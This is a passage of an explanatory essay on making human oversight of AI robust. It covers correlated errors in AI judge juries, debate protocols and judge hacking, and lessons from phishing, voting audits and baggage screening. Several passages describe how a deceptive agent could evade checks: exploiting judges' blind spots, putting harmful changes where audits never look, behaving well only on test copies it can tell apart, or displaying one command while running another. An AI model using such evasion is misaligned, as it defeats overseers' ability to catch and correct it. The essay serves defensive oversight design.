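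Judges may also share mistakes to a lesser degree across all questions. The correlation between their mistakes is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used a formula that treats some questions as harder than others for the whole jury. When they asked one AI model the same question several times and took the majority answer, predictions that assumed independence typically missed the jury's real accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, while the formula's predictions missed by less than one. The table applies the formula to judges with a correlation of 0.2, alongside the other cases.

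| How the mistakes are related | Five judges, each wrong 20% of the time | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.8% | Approaches 0% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 12.8% | 8.0% |
| All wrong together on a tenth of questions, otherwise independent | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Always wrong together | 20.0% | 20.0% |

### How independent real juries are

The best recent measurements come from juries of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

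9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. Unanimous agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges, since it was right 91% of the time rather than 99.99%.

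Kohli reports that human annotators' mistakes were more independent, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions. That comparison is biased in people's favor because the study defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so a misconception that most people share would count as correct. The method therefore can't detect the systematic errors that matter most for a guarantee, though it can show that people's scattered mistakes differ.

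The mistakes of more accurate models are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they provided only as much separate information as 1.4 independent votes. A mixed jury of 11 stronger and weaker models provided as much as 3.8 votes, yet its majority was right slightly less often, 91.5% of the time against 93.3%, so a higher effective number of votes does not guarantee a more accurate verdict.

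An average correlation can also hide a dangerous group of judges. Hossain and colleagues found that the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable, when mistakes concentrate in a few judges. A developer who checks only the average might wrongly conclude that the jury has improved.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated answers. Going from one vote to five raised one small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points. This matters for debate because developers would probably use a model that imitates human verdicts for most of the judging. A jury of copies of that model would use more compute but add hardly any protection.

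### How much of a debate the judge must read

A long chain of argument is a problem for any judge who has to follow all of it, so a design that needs fewer judgments has fewer places to fail. *Debate is efficient with your time* calculates how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (single zeros or ones) that a judge must read to decide correctly. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so an input of a million bits requires only about 20 reads.

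Alice writes out a whole calculation as a network of simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, output and two inputs, and checks whether Bob is right. If the network has a million gates, the name takes about 20 bits, and the output and inputs take three more.

The judge does nearly all of the reads just to find out where to look. A machine can do these reads and can also apply the rule for the gate. A person who did all 23 reads, with a 1% chance of error on each, would finish without a mistake only 79% of the time. A judge who misread the gate's name would usually end up checking a sound gate, so this mistake would tend to favour Alice even if she had lied elsewhere.

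"About 20 reads" therefore doesn't mean 20 human judgments. If the disputed step is whether a flaw in a study is serious enough to dismiss it, a person has to decide, because no table of logic rules gives the answer. The paper's proofs cover only judges that carry out calculations, and they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the count. If a machine does all the reading and a person settles one disputed step, the person's error rate on that step becomes the debate's error rate, so a 2% error rate stays at 2% instead of building up over a chain.

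### Sampling an argument instead of finding its flaw

That arrangement needs a debater who can find the flawed step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a debater can catch a lie without knowing where it is. Like prover-estimator debate, it works for arguments whose conclusions don't depend too much on any small part. But its guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate limited dishonesty only on average.

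In the main example, an AI system called Alice claims that a statistical assumption in its research project is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half of the papers support it, so she has misreported at least a sixth of them. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds that she counted as supporting the assumption. His chance of picking a misreported one is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4.

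If Alice had claimed support from only 50 of 99 papers, a single misreported paper could change the result, and Bob might have a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. Under the protocol, he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Every set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. Bob then picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims form one of those sets, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

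When the conclusion is that a majority of papers support a claim, ρ is 4 if two thirds of them do, 2.25 if nine tenths do, and 6 if only three fifths do. When the conclusion requires 99 subclaims to all be true, ρ is 99, because a single false subclaim could be any of the 99.

Alice then splits the subclaim that Bob picked, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. With d levels of splitting, a lie reaches the human judge, or makes Alice lose earlier, with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, which is 1/16 if ρ is 4 and there are two levels. A single run is weak protection, so the debate has to run many times. After 48 runs, the chance of catching a liar at least once is 1 − (15/16)⁴⁸, or about 95%.

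Checking everything would take far more work, because if Alice splits each claim into 99 parts, two levels of splitting produce 9,801 final questions. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the matter with one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through all 9,801 questions. Li and colleagues reduce the debaters' work but require more human judgments.

The majority example makes the protocol easy to understand but does not show why anyone needs it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that in its own majority-vote experiments, the judge could have estimated the result by sampling about as many items without any AI system arguing. Such protocols become useful when the argument processes the answers further, or when earlier answers determine later questions.

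### When the judge sometimes rejects the truth

The proof that an honest Alice always wins assumes that the human judge never errs. Under that assumption, a loss in any run proves that Alice has lied. The 95% figure relies on this, because a lie counts as caught if she loses even once. Li and colleagues don't offer another rule for combining the runs.

With a real judge, that rule is much too strict. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true subclaims. Over 48 runs, an honest Alice loses at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62%. The repetition that catches liars would also reject most true claims, and training would penalize Alice for making them.

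A threshold can fix this if the errors are random. Suppose the judge also misses 2% of false subclaims. An honest Alice loses 2% of runs. A lying Alice loses at least 8%, because the judge sees a false subclaim in 1/16 of runs and rejects it 98% of the time, and sees a true one in the other 15/16 and rejects it 2% of the time. If Alice may lose up to five runs out of 130, an honest Alice fails about 4.7% of the time and a lying one escapes about 4.7% of the time. Forty-eight runs would be too few. If Alice could lose up to two of them, an honest Alice would fail 7% of the time and a lying one would escape 25% of the time.

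The next table shows how many runs it takes to keep both kinds of mistake at about 5%, with ρ still 4 and two levels.

| Judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates | Runs an honest Alice loses | Runs a lying Alice loses, at least | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.25% | 47 |
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 130 |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | About 470 |
| 30% | 30% | 32.5% | About 3,700 |

The gap between honest and lying Alices is (1 − a − b) ÷ ρᵈ, where a and b are the judge's two error rates. A less accurate judge or a longer argument narrows the gap. With four levels instead of two, a perfect judge would need about 770 runs, but a judge with 2% error rates would need about 16,000. A model that imitates the judge might do some of this work, but then the model's mistakes would be the ones that matter.

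The threshold also requires subclaims to be drawn fairly. In the published protocol Bob picks them, which is harmless if the judge is perfect, because an honest Alice wins on every subclaim. But if the judge would always reject the same 2% of true subclaims, about 196 of the 9,801 final questions would be ones an honest Alice loses. A dishonest Bob who knew which ones could steer every run to one of them, and she would lose all 130 runs. The probabilities for the draw follow from a published formula, so a machine could make it instead.

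A fair draw does not stop Alice from placing her lies where the judge won't see them. In the two-level example, she can support a false conclusion only by lying about one in six subclaims and one in six of the final questions under each of those. Those lies affect 1/36, or 2.8%, of all the final questions. If the judge has a blind spot covering exactly those questions, Bob will reach a lie in at least one run out of 16, but the judge will approve it every time, so more runs would not help.

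### Letting the opponent overwrite the judge

UK AISI's 2025 proposal, described earlier, lets Bob overwrite the judge's answers on up to an ε share of questions. This protects against false acceptances, even though Bob may be dishonest. If Alice's claim is false and the judge's mistakes would let it pass, an honest Bob can overwrite exactly those mistakes with correct answers, so Alice in effect faces a perfect judge.

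A dishonest Bob can also use the same power to replace correct answers with wrong ones, so the protocol rejects true claims whose support is too fragile.

The list of answers Bob wants to change could be impossibly long, so UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, Cliff decides whether to reject it, and the protocol then resets him so that he can't adapt to earlier requests. To check that Cliff stays within his allowance, the protocol tests him on a random sample of questions. If he rejects none of 300, we can be 95% confident that he rejects fewer than about 1%. This check takes no human time because it measures only how often Cliff rejects answers, not whether he is right.

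However, Cliff must work out in advance which answers to reject anywhere in the argument, which could be very hard. Developers might let him decide gradually as the debate proceeds, but different branches may need the same human answer, and UK AISI doesn't know how to divide the allowance between them. Debaters with limited computing power could correct the judge's mistakes only if the affected questions could be described briefly enough, for example as "questions about probability".

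### How training can multiply the error

Suppose someone measures the judge's error rate, ε, on ordinary questions, and training then makes no question more than r times as likely. Each question the judge gets wrong comes up at most r times as often, so the error rate on the new mix is at most r × ε. If ε is 1% and r is 20, the judge could be wrong up to 20% of the time. If r is 100, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing.

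Debaters could easily produce a large r, because winning may depend on obscure questions that people almost never ask. Developers can avoid relying on r by measuring the judge's errors on the induced distribution. UK AISI notes that this distribution is always available, since developers can run the debaters and record which questions reach the judge. But the measurement applies only to those debaters, and further training may change the distribution again.

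Wei Dai's comparison with an oracle for computer programs showed that even a correct ε can give Bob too much power, because one debate draws on only a tiny fraction of all questions. One response is to measure ε separately for each debate, as a share of the final questions that the debate could reach. This also gives a way to answer another of Wei Dai's questions, about what kinds of claims have arguments that survive such errors. The table gives the approximate share of final questions that Bob must overwrite to defeat a true claim, assuming that a claim at each level is true if most of its subclaims are and that every final question counts equally.

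| Share of subclaims that are true at each level | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 17% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Three quarters | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| All | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

If a conclusion instead needs every subclaim to be true, Bob has to overwrite only one answer, however many levels there are. Ordinary mathematical proofs and many safety cases have this form.

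Wei Dai also doubted that anyone could measure ε. One reply suggested raising its assumed value until the AI systems stopped making useful progress. In a field where arguments typically have three levels and two thirds support, progress would stop when the assumed value reached about 0.5%, even if the real error rate were 10%.

The measured error rates suggest that this gap is a serious problem. People comparing two codes missed 1% to 10% of attacks in the better experiments, so they could serve as judges for a short argument with strong support. Debate judges were wrong on 15% to 40% of whole questions, though people may do better on the small questions at the end of a debate. Even so, an argument with three levels and two thirds support would need judges who were wrong on fewer than one final question in 200.

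Adding more evidence at each level to make an argument sturdier runs into the same difficulty as juries. If ten papers all rely on one flawed dataset, a single wrong answer about the dataset affects all ten. Prover-estimator debate also relies on independent pieces of evidence to make its arguments stable. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* notes that the protocol's designers acknowledged that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", which means that asking the human judge won't reveal whether the evidence is independent. UK AISI lists a more general solution as an open problem. It asks whether arguments in ordinary language could have theorems like those that show engineers how to build reliable computers from parts that sometimes fail.

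### Judge hacking

A debater can benefit from a judge's errors without changing the judge's average error rate. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines debates that repeatedly split a claim. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. It also argues that the judge must do well on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average.

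The number of reachable claims grows quickly with depth. Suppose the judge would wrongly reject 1% of true final questions, and a dishonest Bob knows which ones. If Alice splits each claim into ten and Bob chooses which to pursue, two levels give him 100 final questions. The chance that the judge would wrongly reject at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With three levels he has 1,000 questions and is almost certain to find one, so he can defeat nearly every true claim he is allowed to pursue to that depth.

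Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a possible defence. If three judges have independent blind spots of 1% each, at least two of them are wrong on only about 0.03% of questions. Bob's chance of finding a question that defeats the majority is then about 3% with two levels of splitting, 26% with three, and 95% with four, which produce 10,000 questions. Bob can still defeat a diverse jury by searching through a long enough argument. If the judges share one blind spot, the jury provides no protection at any depth.

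Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas with juries of AI judges, some of which were instructed to start with false beliefs. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of a seven-member jury with different models and personas from 58% to 64%, but it did not help juries of similar judges. In juries of three similar judges, a lone correct judge gave in to the others 26% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge accepted the right answer only 18% of the time. Because the diverse juries varied both models and personas, the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. It also used fixed statements and did not let debaters search for the questions juries handle worst, so it measured average performance rather than the worst case, which Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial.

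Experiments are needed to tell whether training would find these weaknesses, because the theorems describe only what the best possible players would do. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AI systems to play a version of prover-estimator debate. The systems either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information, rather than settling into the honest play that the theory predicts. The weak point was the AI estimator, not a human judge, but the result still means that a developer can't assume training will produce the behaviour a proof relies on. The error calculation therefore has to use the questions and tactics that the trained systems actually produce.

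## Changing the design so that it tolerates inattentive or mistaken people

When a guarantee fails at realistic error rates, the designer can try to improve people's judgment or make the outcome depend less on it. The phishing trials gave little reason to rely on training. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) starts with the system instead. The designer lists every point where security depends on a human action, automates what a machine can do well enough, works out how people are likely to fail at the rest, and finds ways to support them. If people still fail too often, the designer repeats the steps.

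### Removing the human step

Early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about every virus they found. By 2008, many repaired or isolated infected files without asking. Cranor would automate a decision like this unless the user has knowledge or skill that the software lacks. For example, a user may recognise that an email attachment is out of character for the colleague who sent it.

A designer may reject an imperfect tool, then return to it after measuring people and finding that they do worse. Claude Code's permission prompts are an example. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, whereas the human testers refused 13.6%. If a person reviewed everything the classifier let through, did no better than the testers, and made mistakes independently of the classifier, 9.5% of dangerous commands would still run (0.11 × 0.864), compared with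 11% without the person. Fewer prompts might make the person more alert, but even someone who refused half of the remaining dangerous commands would let 5.5% of the original total run. The mistakes also might not be independent, because a command disguised well enough to pass the classifier might look harmless to a person too.

A machine check can be reliable and still cover only part of what matters. Researchers have designed automatic replacements for the key comparison that most messaging users never complete. Users' phones check a log of which key belongs to which account, which exposes a server that swaps keys. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026) describes an attack that gets around such logs with a fake account. The attack works however careful the user is, because the fake account's keys are consistent and the log doesn't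 establish whether the account belongs to the user's friend.

Many automatic checks on AI work have the same gap, as did the simple tests that let faulty programs past Wen and colleagues' raters. If a reviewer treats a pass as approval of the whole program, the check may make things worse. The screen should show what the machine has not checked and leave that for the reviewer to judge.

For an irreversible action, an 11% miss rate is too high whether the reviewer is a person or a machine. The designer can instead remove the agent's ability to take that action. An agent without the password to a live database can't delete it, no matter who approves the command. This works only for harms that the designer can name in advance, and only if the agent can do its job without that ability.

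### Supporting the person who remains

Cranor offers a checklist for each step that still needs a person. Will the person notice the message and keep reading long enough to take it in? Will they understand it, know what to do, believe it is worth doing and be able to do it? She also uses the psychologist James Reason's distinction between mistakes, lapses and slips, which call for different remedies.

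A mistake is a plan that would fail even if the person carried it out perfectly. For example, someone might open an attachment because it came from a friend, when a virus on the friend's computer sent it. A code reviewer makes a similar mistake by approving a change because all the tests passed, when none of them covers the change. A note listing the lines the tests never ran might help the reviewer, but a brighter warning wouldn't.

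A lapse is a forgotten step, as when a reviewer plans to read a file after a phone call, forgets, and approves it unread. The software can keep the approval button inactive until the reviewer has opened the file, though it can't make the reviewer read it. A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly, such as pressing "approve" instead of "reject". Designers can put the buttons further apart and allow a few seconds to undo the choice.

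People also need to see whether their action worked. A reviewer who rejects a command should be able to confirm that the agent has stopped, because it might reach the same result with a different command. Cranor adds that frequent warnings about minor hazards can lead people to ignore similar warnings about serious ones. Requiring approval for every renamed file therefore makes reviewers more likely to ignore the prompt about deleting a database.

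Such support helps most when people have something to check against, as the Ann Arbor voters with a list did, and least when they lack the knowledge to judge.

### Making the habitual act the safe one

These supports still need a person who is trying to check. In *Conditioned-safe ceremonies and a user study of an application to web authentication*, Karlof, Tygar and Wagner (2009) designed for people who act out of habit. In a conditioned-safe ceremony, the action that becomes automatic through repetition also protects the user. The design relies partly on forcing functions, which stop a user from proceeding until a critical step is complete. Radke and colleagues observe that people will go through a security decision if it is the only way to reach their goal. The designer therefore has to make that decision safe for someone who isn't thinking about it.

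Karlof and colleagues applied the idea to banks and other websites that recognise a customer's computer by a small file stored on it. When the customer logs in from a new computer, the site needs another proof of identity. Many sites asked challenge questions, such as the name of a favourite teacher. Every genuine login from a new computer trains the customer to answer such questions when asked, and a fake site can ask the same ones and pass the answers to the real site.

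The alternative was to email the customer a link that works only once. The customer learns to click the link, which opens the real site and makes the link useless to anyone else. To steal the link, an attacker has to persuade the customer to do something unfamiliar with it before clicking it.

The researchers compared the two methods in a study with 200 participants. Karlof, Tygar and Wagner's *A User Study Design for Comparing the Security of Registration Protocols* sets out the plan. Participants believed the research was about predicting successful films. They logged in from their own computers over seven days and earned $20, plus up to $3 for each prediction. The first login after the fifth prediction led to a simulated attack.

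One group used challenge questions, and the fake site asked those questions. Four groups used emailed links. The fake site told them that the registration system had a problem and that they should not click the link. It asked two of the groups to copy the link into a box on the page, and the other two to forward the email to an address that resembled the real one. For each attack, one group had seen warnings against it in earlier emails and the other had not. The attack succeeded if the participant handed over the link before clicking it.

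Emailed links were significantly more secure than challenge questions, but this doesn't show that emailed links would withstand an attacker with a more convincing story. The study tested only persuasion, because the researchers couldn't ethically infect participants' computers or take over their email accounts. Participants had at most $41 at stake, and some may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the researchers' own. Both factors could have made the attacks more successful than they would be against a real bank's customers.

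*Is it too late for PAKE?*, by Engler, Karlof and colleagues, describes how a secure login method can fail when users can still log in the old, insecure way. PAKE is a family of login protocols in which the user and the site each prove that they know the password without revealing it, so a fake site learns nothing. But this protects users only if they type the password into a special box controlled by the browser. A fake site can instead show an ordinary password form, which people are used to filling in, or imitate the special box. In an earlier experiment with a similar tool called Web Wallet, some users who saw both the imitation and the real box assumed that the browser had malfunctioned and closed the real one. Others may return to the old form when a genuine login fails. Engler and colleagues conclude that a site can be certain of engaging users' attention only when it has removed the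 old form altogether.

An AI agent's approval screen could use the same principle. The habitual click on "approve" would run a command only on a disposable copy of the files, and changing the real system would require a different action that people rarely take. A deceptive agent might then ask the user to paste the command into another window, much as the fake site asked for the link. To block this, the real system has to reject any change that did not come through the approved route.

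Conditioned safety doesn't carry over to judging debates or answers, because it relies on one act always being right. Clicking the link is always right, but the judge should sometimes choose Alice and sometimes Bob, so a habit of choosing either one would make the verdict worthless.

### Pooling many weak checks

Even careless people can be a strong defence against attacks that have to succeed many times. Suppose a voter has a 5% chance of reporting a ballot that the voting machine misprinted, slightly less than the rate in Ann Arbor. If the machine misprints 60 ballots, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. If one misprinted ballot is enough to decide the election, the chance is only 5%, even though the voters are just as careless.

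Phishing reports work in the same way, because one employee's report can lead the company to delete the email from everyone else's inbox. If 2% of recipients report a phishing email, a campaign that reaches 150 people has a 95% chance of producing at least one report. In their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues also found that employees' reports let the company detect new campaigns quickly and that the extra work was manageable. Reporting doesn't give the same protection against an email written for a single victim, because nobody else receives it.

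The developer of an AI agent could pool evidence from thousands of users. Suppose the agent tends to run a particular harmful command, and each user refuses it with the testers' probability of 13.6%. After 20 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one user has refused. But users will on average have approved the command about six times before the first refusal. The developer also learns nothing from a refusal unless the software records it and someone investigates. Pooling therefore suits harms that are small or reversible.

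Designers can sometimes break one large risk into many small ones. A spending limit might force a dishonest agent to make 60 payments instead of one. If each payment has a 5% chance of being reported, an average of 19 will go through before the first report. The limit should therefore be low enough that the owner can afford 19 bad payments.

When a single irreversible act could do the damage, the designer can show the same request to several people and let any one of them stop it. If five of Anthropic's testers each approved 86.4% of dangerous commands and made mistakes independently, they would approve 98% of those commands by majority vote, but only 48% if one refusal were enough to block a command. Letting one person block a command also stops more harmless ones. If each reviewer refused 3% of harmless commands at random, the five would together block 14% of them.

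As with juries, adding people doesn't help against a blind spot that they all share.

### Reports that someone else can check

Pooled reports also have to stand out from false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people vote and 0.5% of them complain by mistake, perhaps because they misremember whom they chose, so officials receive about 50 false complaints. Sixty altered ballots at a 5% reporting rate would add about three genuine complaints, which is well within the ordinary variation from one election to the next. The 95% chance of at least one genuine report is of little use if nobody can distinguish it from the false ones.

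If officials ignore the first 60 complaints, the attack succeeds, but if they stop the election after one complaint, any confused or dishonest voter can stop it. So they need evidence that settles an individual case.

A ballot printed with the wrong name doesn't prove that the voting machine made an error, because the voter may have touched the wrong name and nobody else saw the choice. A receipt is stronger evidence if the voter could not have forged it. Suppose an election authority promises to publish every ballot it accepts and gives each voter a digitally signed code for their accepted ballot. A voter whose ballot is missing from the published ones can then show the code, and anyone can verify the signature. One such report is enough to show that the authority broke its promise, even if many other voters complain by mistake.

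AI developers can create similar evidence by keeping a tamper-resistant record of what the user asked, what the agent displayed and what it then did. If the agent displayed one command and ran another, the record shows the mismatch. A report of a hidden action is much easier to act on with this record than with only a user's memory that "the assistant deleted my files".

The record is less useful when the dispute is about judgment. A transcript can prove that a debater's argument was misleading only if someone can show what was misleading about it. If a judge feels manipulated but can't explain why, the feeling is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove manipulation.

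### A guarantee that includes what voters do

*Ceremonies for End-to-End Verifiable Elections* (Kiayias, Zacharias and Zhang, 2017) shows how to build human behaviour into a guarantee of this kind. It studies Helios, an online voting system that lets voters check whether it has counted their votes correctly. The voter's computer encrypts the vote, and the election authority posts the encrypted vote on a public board. A mathematical proof shows that the published total matches the encrypted votes. Two ways to cheat remain, because the voter's computer can encrypt a vote for a different candidate, or the authority can replace a ballot after posting it.

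Before casting an encrypted ballot, a voter can ask the computer to reveal the random numbers it used for the encryption, then use a second device to test whether the ballot contains the right choice. A tested ballot no longer counts, so the computer prepares a new one, which the voter can test or cast. After casting a ballot, the voter can look for its code on the public board.

Neither check protects an election if nobody performs it. Kiayias and colleagues cite a study of another verifiable system in which about 23 of 747 people performed a check. Earlier definitions of verifiability did not account for such behaviour, and one proof for Helios assumed that voters flip coins to decide whether to test, with no limit on the number of tests.

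In the new definition, the attacker controls the election authority and the voters' computers. The attacker wins by changing the result by at least δ votes while no more than φ honest voters complain and every check of the public board passes. For the attack to count, at least θ honest voters must also succeed in casting a ballot, so the attacker can't win by blocking everyone. The system meets the guarantee if the attacker's chance of winning is at most ε when voters behave according to a stated distribution. That distribution gives the probability that a voter makes a given number of tests, including none, looks at the board, and complains if something goes wrong.

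In this form, the assumption about people can be measured, and Kiayias and colleagues measured it in elections held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts in the mathematics behind Helios. About 68% of voters cast their first ballot without testing it, and only 8.4% of those voters later checked the board. An authority that replaced n of those voters' ballots would go unnoticed with a probability of about 0.916^n.

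The researchers applied this rate to the actual margins between the last winning candidate and the first losing one. The attacks are hypothetical, and some of the elections took place before the association adopted Helios. The vote counts follow from the published percentages.

| Election | Voters | Votes needed to change the result | Chance that nobody would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 312 | 1 | 92% |
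| 2009 | 325 | 16 | 25% |
| 2013 | 637 | 19 | 19% |
| 2010 | 475 | 41 | 3% |
| 2012 | 518 | 60 | 0.5% |

The same voters thus gave strong protection in 2012 and almost none in 2008. The chance of detection depends on the number of altered votes, not their share. Changing 16 votes has a 25% chance of going unnoticed whether there are 500 voters (3.2% of the total) or 5,000 (0.3%). Large elections are safer mainly because an attacker usually has to change more votes.

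The calculation also depends on the attacker not knowing who checks. In the version of Helios that Kiayias and colleagues analysed, an honest official hands out login details at random, so the attacker can't match a ballot to a particular voter's habits. But an AI assistant usually works with the same person for months, and may learn that this user reads short commands but never long ones. A developer who applies the average user's refusal rate to such an assistant will overestimate the protection.

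A guarantee for an AI agent could take the same form. If users report at least 5% of harmful changes, independently of which changes the agent makes, and the company stops the agent after the first confirmed report, then the chance of 60 harmful changes all going unreported is below 5%. Every part of this guarantee can be measured or challenged, whereas "a human reviews all changes" offers nothing comparable to test.

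### Audits that the system cannot predict

The designer can have a few skilled people examine a random sample instead of waiting for reports. Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 changes to a company's software and 100 of them are harmful. A reviewer who never misses a flaw has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful change in a random sample of 300, while one who misses half of them needs a sample of about 600 for the same chance. Either sample is far less work than reading everything, so the reviewer can spend much longer on each change.

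If only one of the 10,000 changes is harmful, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Pooled reports have the same limit. Random audits also need something trustworthy to compare against. Officials can audit a vote count by comparing a sample of paper ballots with the machines' records, but only if the ballots are right.

The sample has to be unpredictable to an opponent who has watched earlier audits. In a workshop talk summarised on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2009), the researcher James Pita described a method for placing police dogs at the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other observes it before acting.

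A simplified version has two terminals and one dog. An attack is worth 3 to the attacker at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, but nothing if the dog is at that terminal. If the dog is always at A, the attacker goes to B and gains 1. If the dog is at A three quarters of the time, at random, the attacker can expect 0.75 at either terminal and cannot find a better choice by watching. Auditors of AI work can likewise examine dangerous kinds of change more often, as long as every kind that could do harm has some chance of being examined.

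People are bad at being unpredictable without help. Cranor gives the example of passwords made from pictures of faces. Users tended to choose attractive faces of their own race, which made the passwords easier to guess. Predictability was a more serious problem among Helios voters. In a poll of computer science students in Athens, 59% tested at least one ballot, but 93% of those stopped after exactly one. A computer programmed to cheat could encrypt the first ballot correctly, wait until the voter had tested it, and then cheat on the second, with only a 7% chance of another test.

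More testing can weaken the guarantee if it becomes predictable. Kiayias and colleagues simulated 250,000 well-trained voters who decided at random whether to test each ballot, up to a maximum of ten tests. They assumed that officials would tolerate complaints from at most 0.1% of voters. When voters tested with a probability of 50%, the proof guaranteed a 90% chance of detecting a change to 0.9% of the votes. At 75%, the change had to reach 14.8% for the same guarantee. About 5.6% of these more diligent voters would use all ten tests, after which the computer could predict with certainty that the next ballot was real.

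For AI systems, a machine should therefore choose the sample of work to audit, and only after the agent has committed to the finished work. An agent that learns beforehand which piece will be audited can do only that piece honestly. Helios follows this order by making the computer encrypt the ballot before the voter chooses whether to test it.

Drawing the sample late protects the audit only if the agent can't predict which changes will be picked. If auditors never examine work done at night, or skip files above a certain length, the agent can put the harmful changes there. The 300 audited changes would then all be clean, and the auditors would wrongly infer that the rest were clean too.

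The order also causes a problem for irreversible actions, because an audit after the action comes too late. Helios avoids this by testing ballots that it will never count. An AI developer can similarly run a random share of proposed actions on a copy of the real system and examine the results. But the computer in Helios cannot distinguish test ballots from real ones until the voter decides, whereas a copied system may differ from the real one in its dates, traffic or number of users. An agent that notices the difference can behave well in every test and still cause harm the first time the action is real.

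## Testing the judge in use and stating what has been shown

The miss rates cited so far come from experiments on people other than the judge, often doing a different task. A developer can replace these estimates with a measured rate by adding items with known answers to the judge's ordinary work and counting the mistakes. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way.

### False weapons in real bags

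Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added the image. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false image. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold must take extra training.

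*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. It compared the hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past some of the same screeners. Screeners with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost half again the odds of catching the real item. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. The scores can therefore show which screeners are weaker, but they overstate how many real items a screener would catch.

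It is less clear whether the tests improve detection. Hit rates rose over the four years, but screeners may only have learned to recognise the images. The average screener saw 345 of them every six months, or about 2,760 in four years. The airport's two image collections held at most about 500 different items at a time, each shown from four angles, so a long-serving screener would have seen most items several times. The researchers also had no usable record of false alarms, so they could not rule out that hit rates rose because screeners pressed the button more often.

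An experiment by Wolfe's group on newly trained screeners gives better evidence of a benefit. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners found more weapons when the researchers made weapons common, and the improvement lasted after weapons became rare again. With projected images, screeners see weapons only slightly more often, so the effect could be smaller.

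False images also have to look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that in about one image in six, the added item lay at an odd angle to the things around it. In one image, a bomb sat askew in a tray where a laptop, watch and belt lay straight. Such items were easier to spot, and they estimate that without this clue the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but a person who learns to look for such clues can do well on the tests and still miss real threats.

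### Planting flaws in AI work

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose similar tests for the people who review AI agents' work. A developer would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and record how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. AI companies have let outsiders test their monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who follow up the monitors' alarms. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used the same technique on permission prompts.

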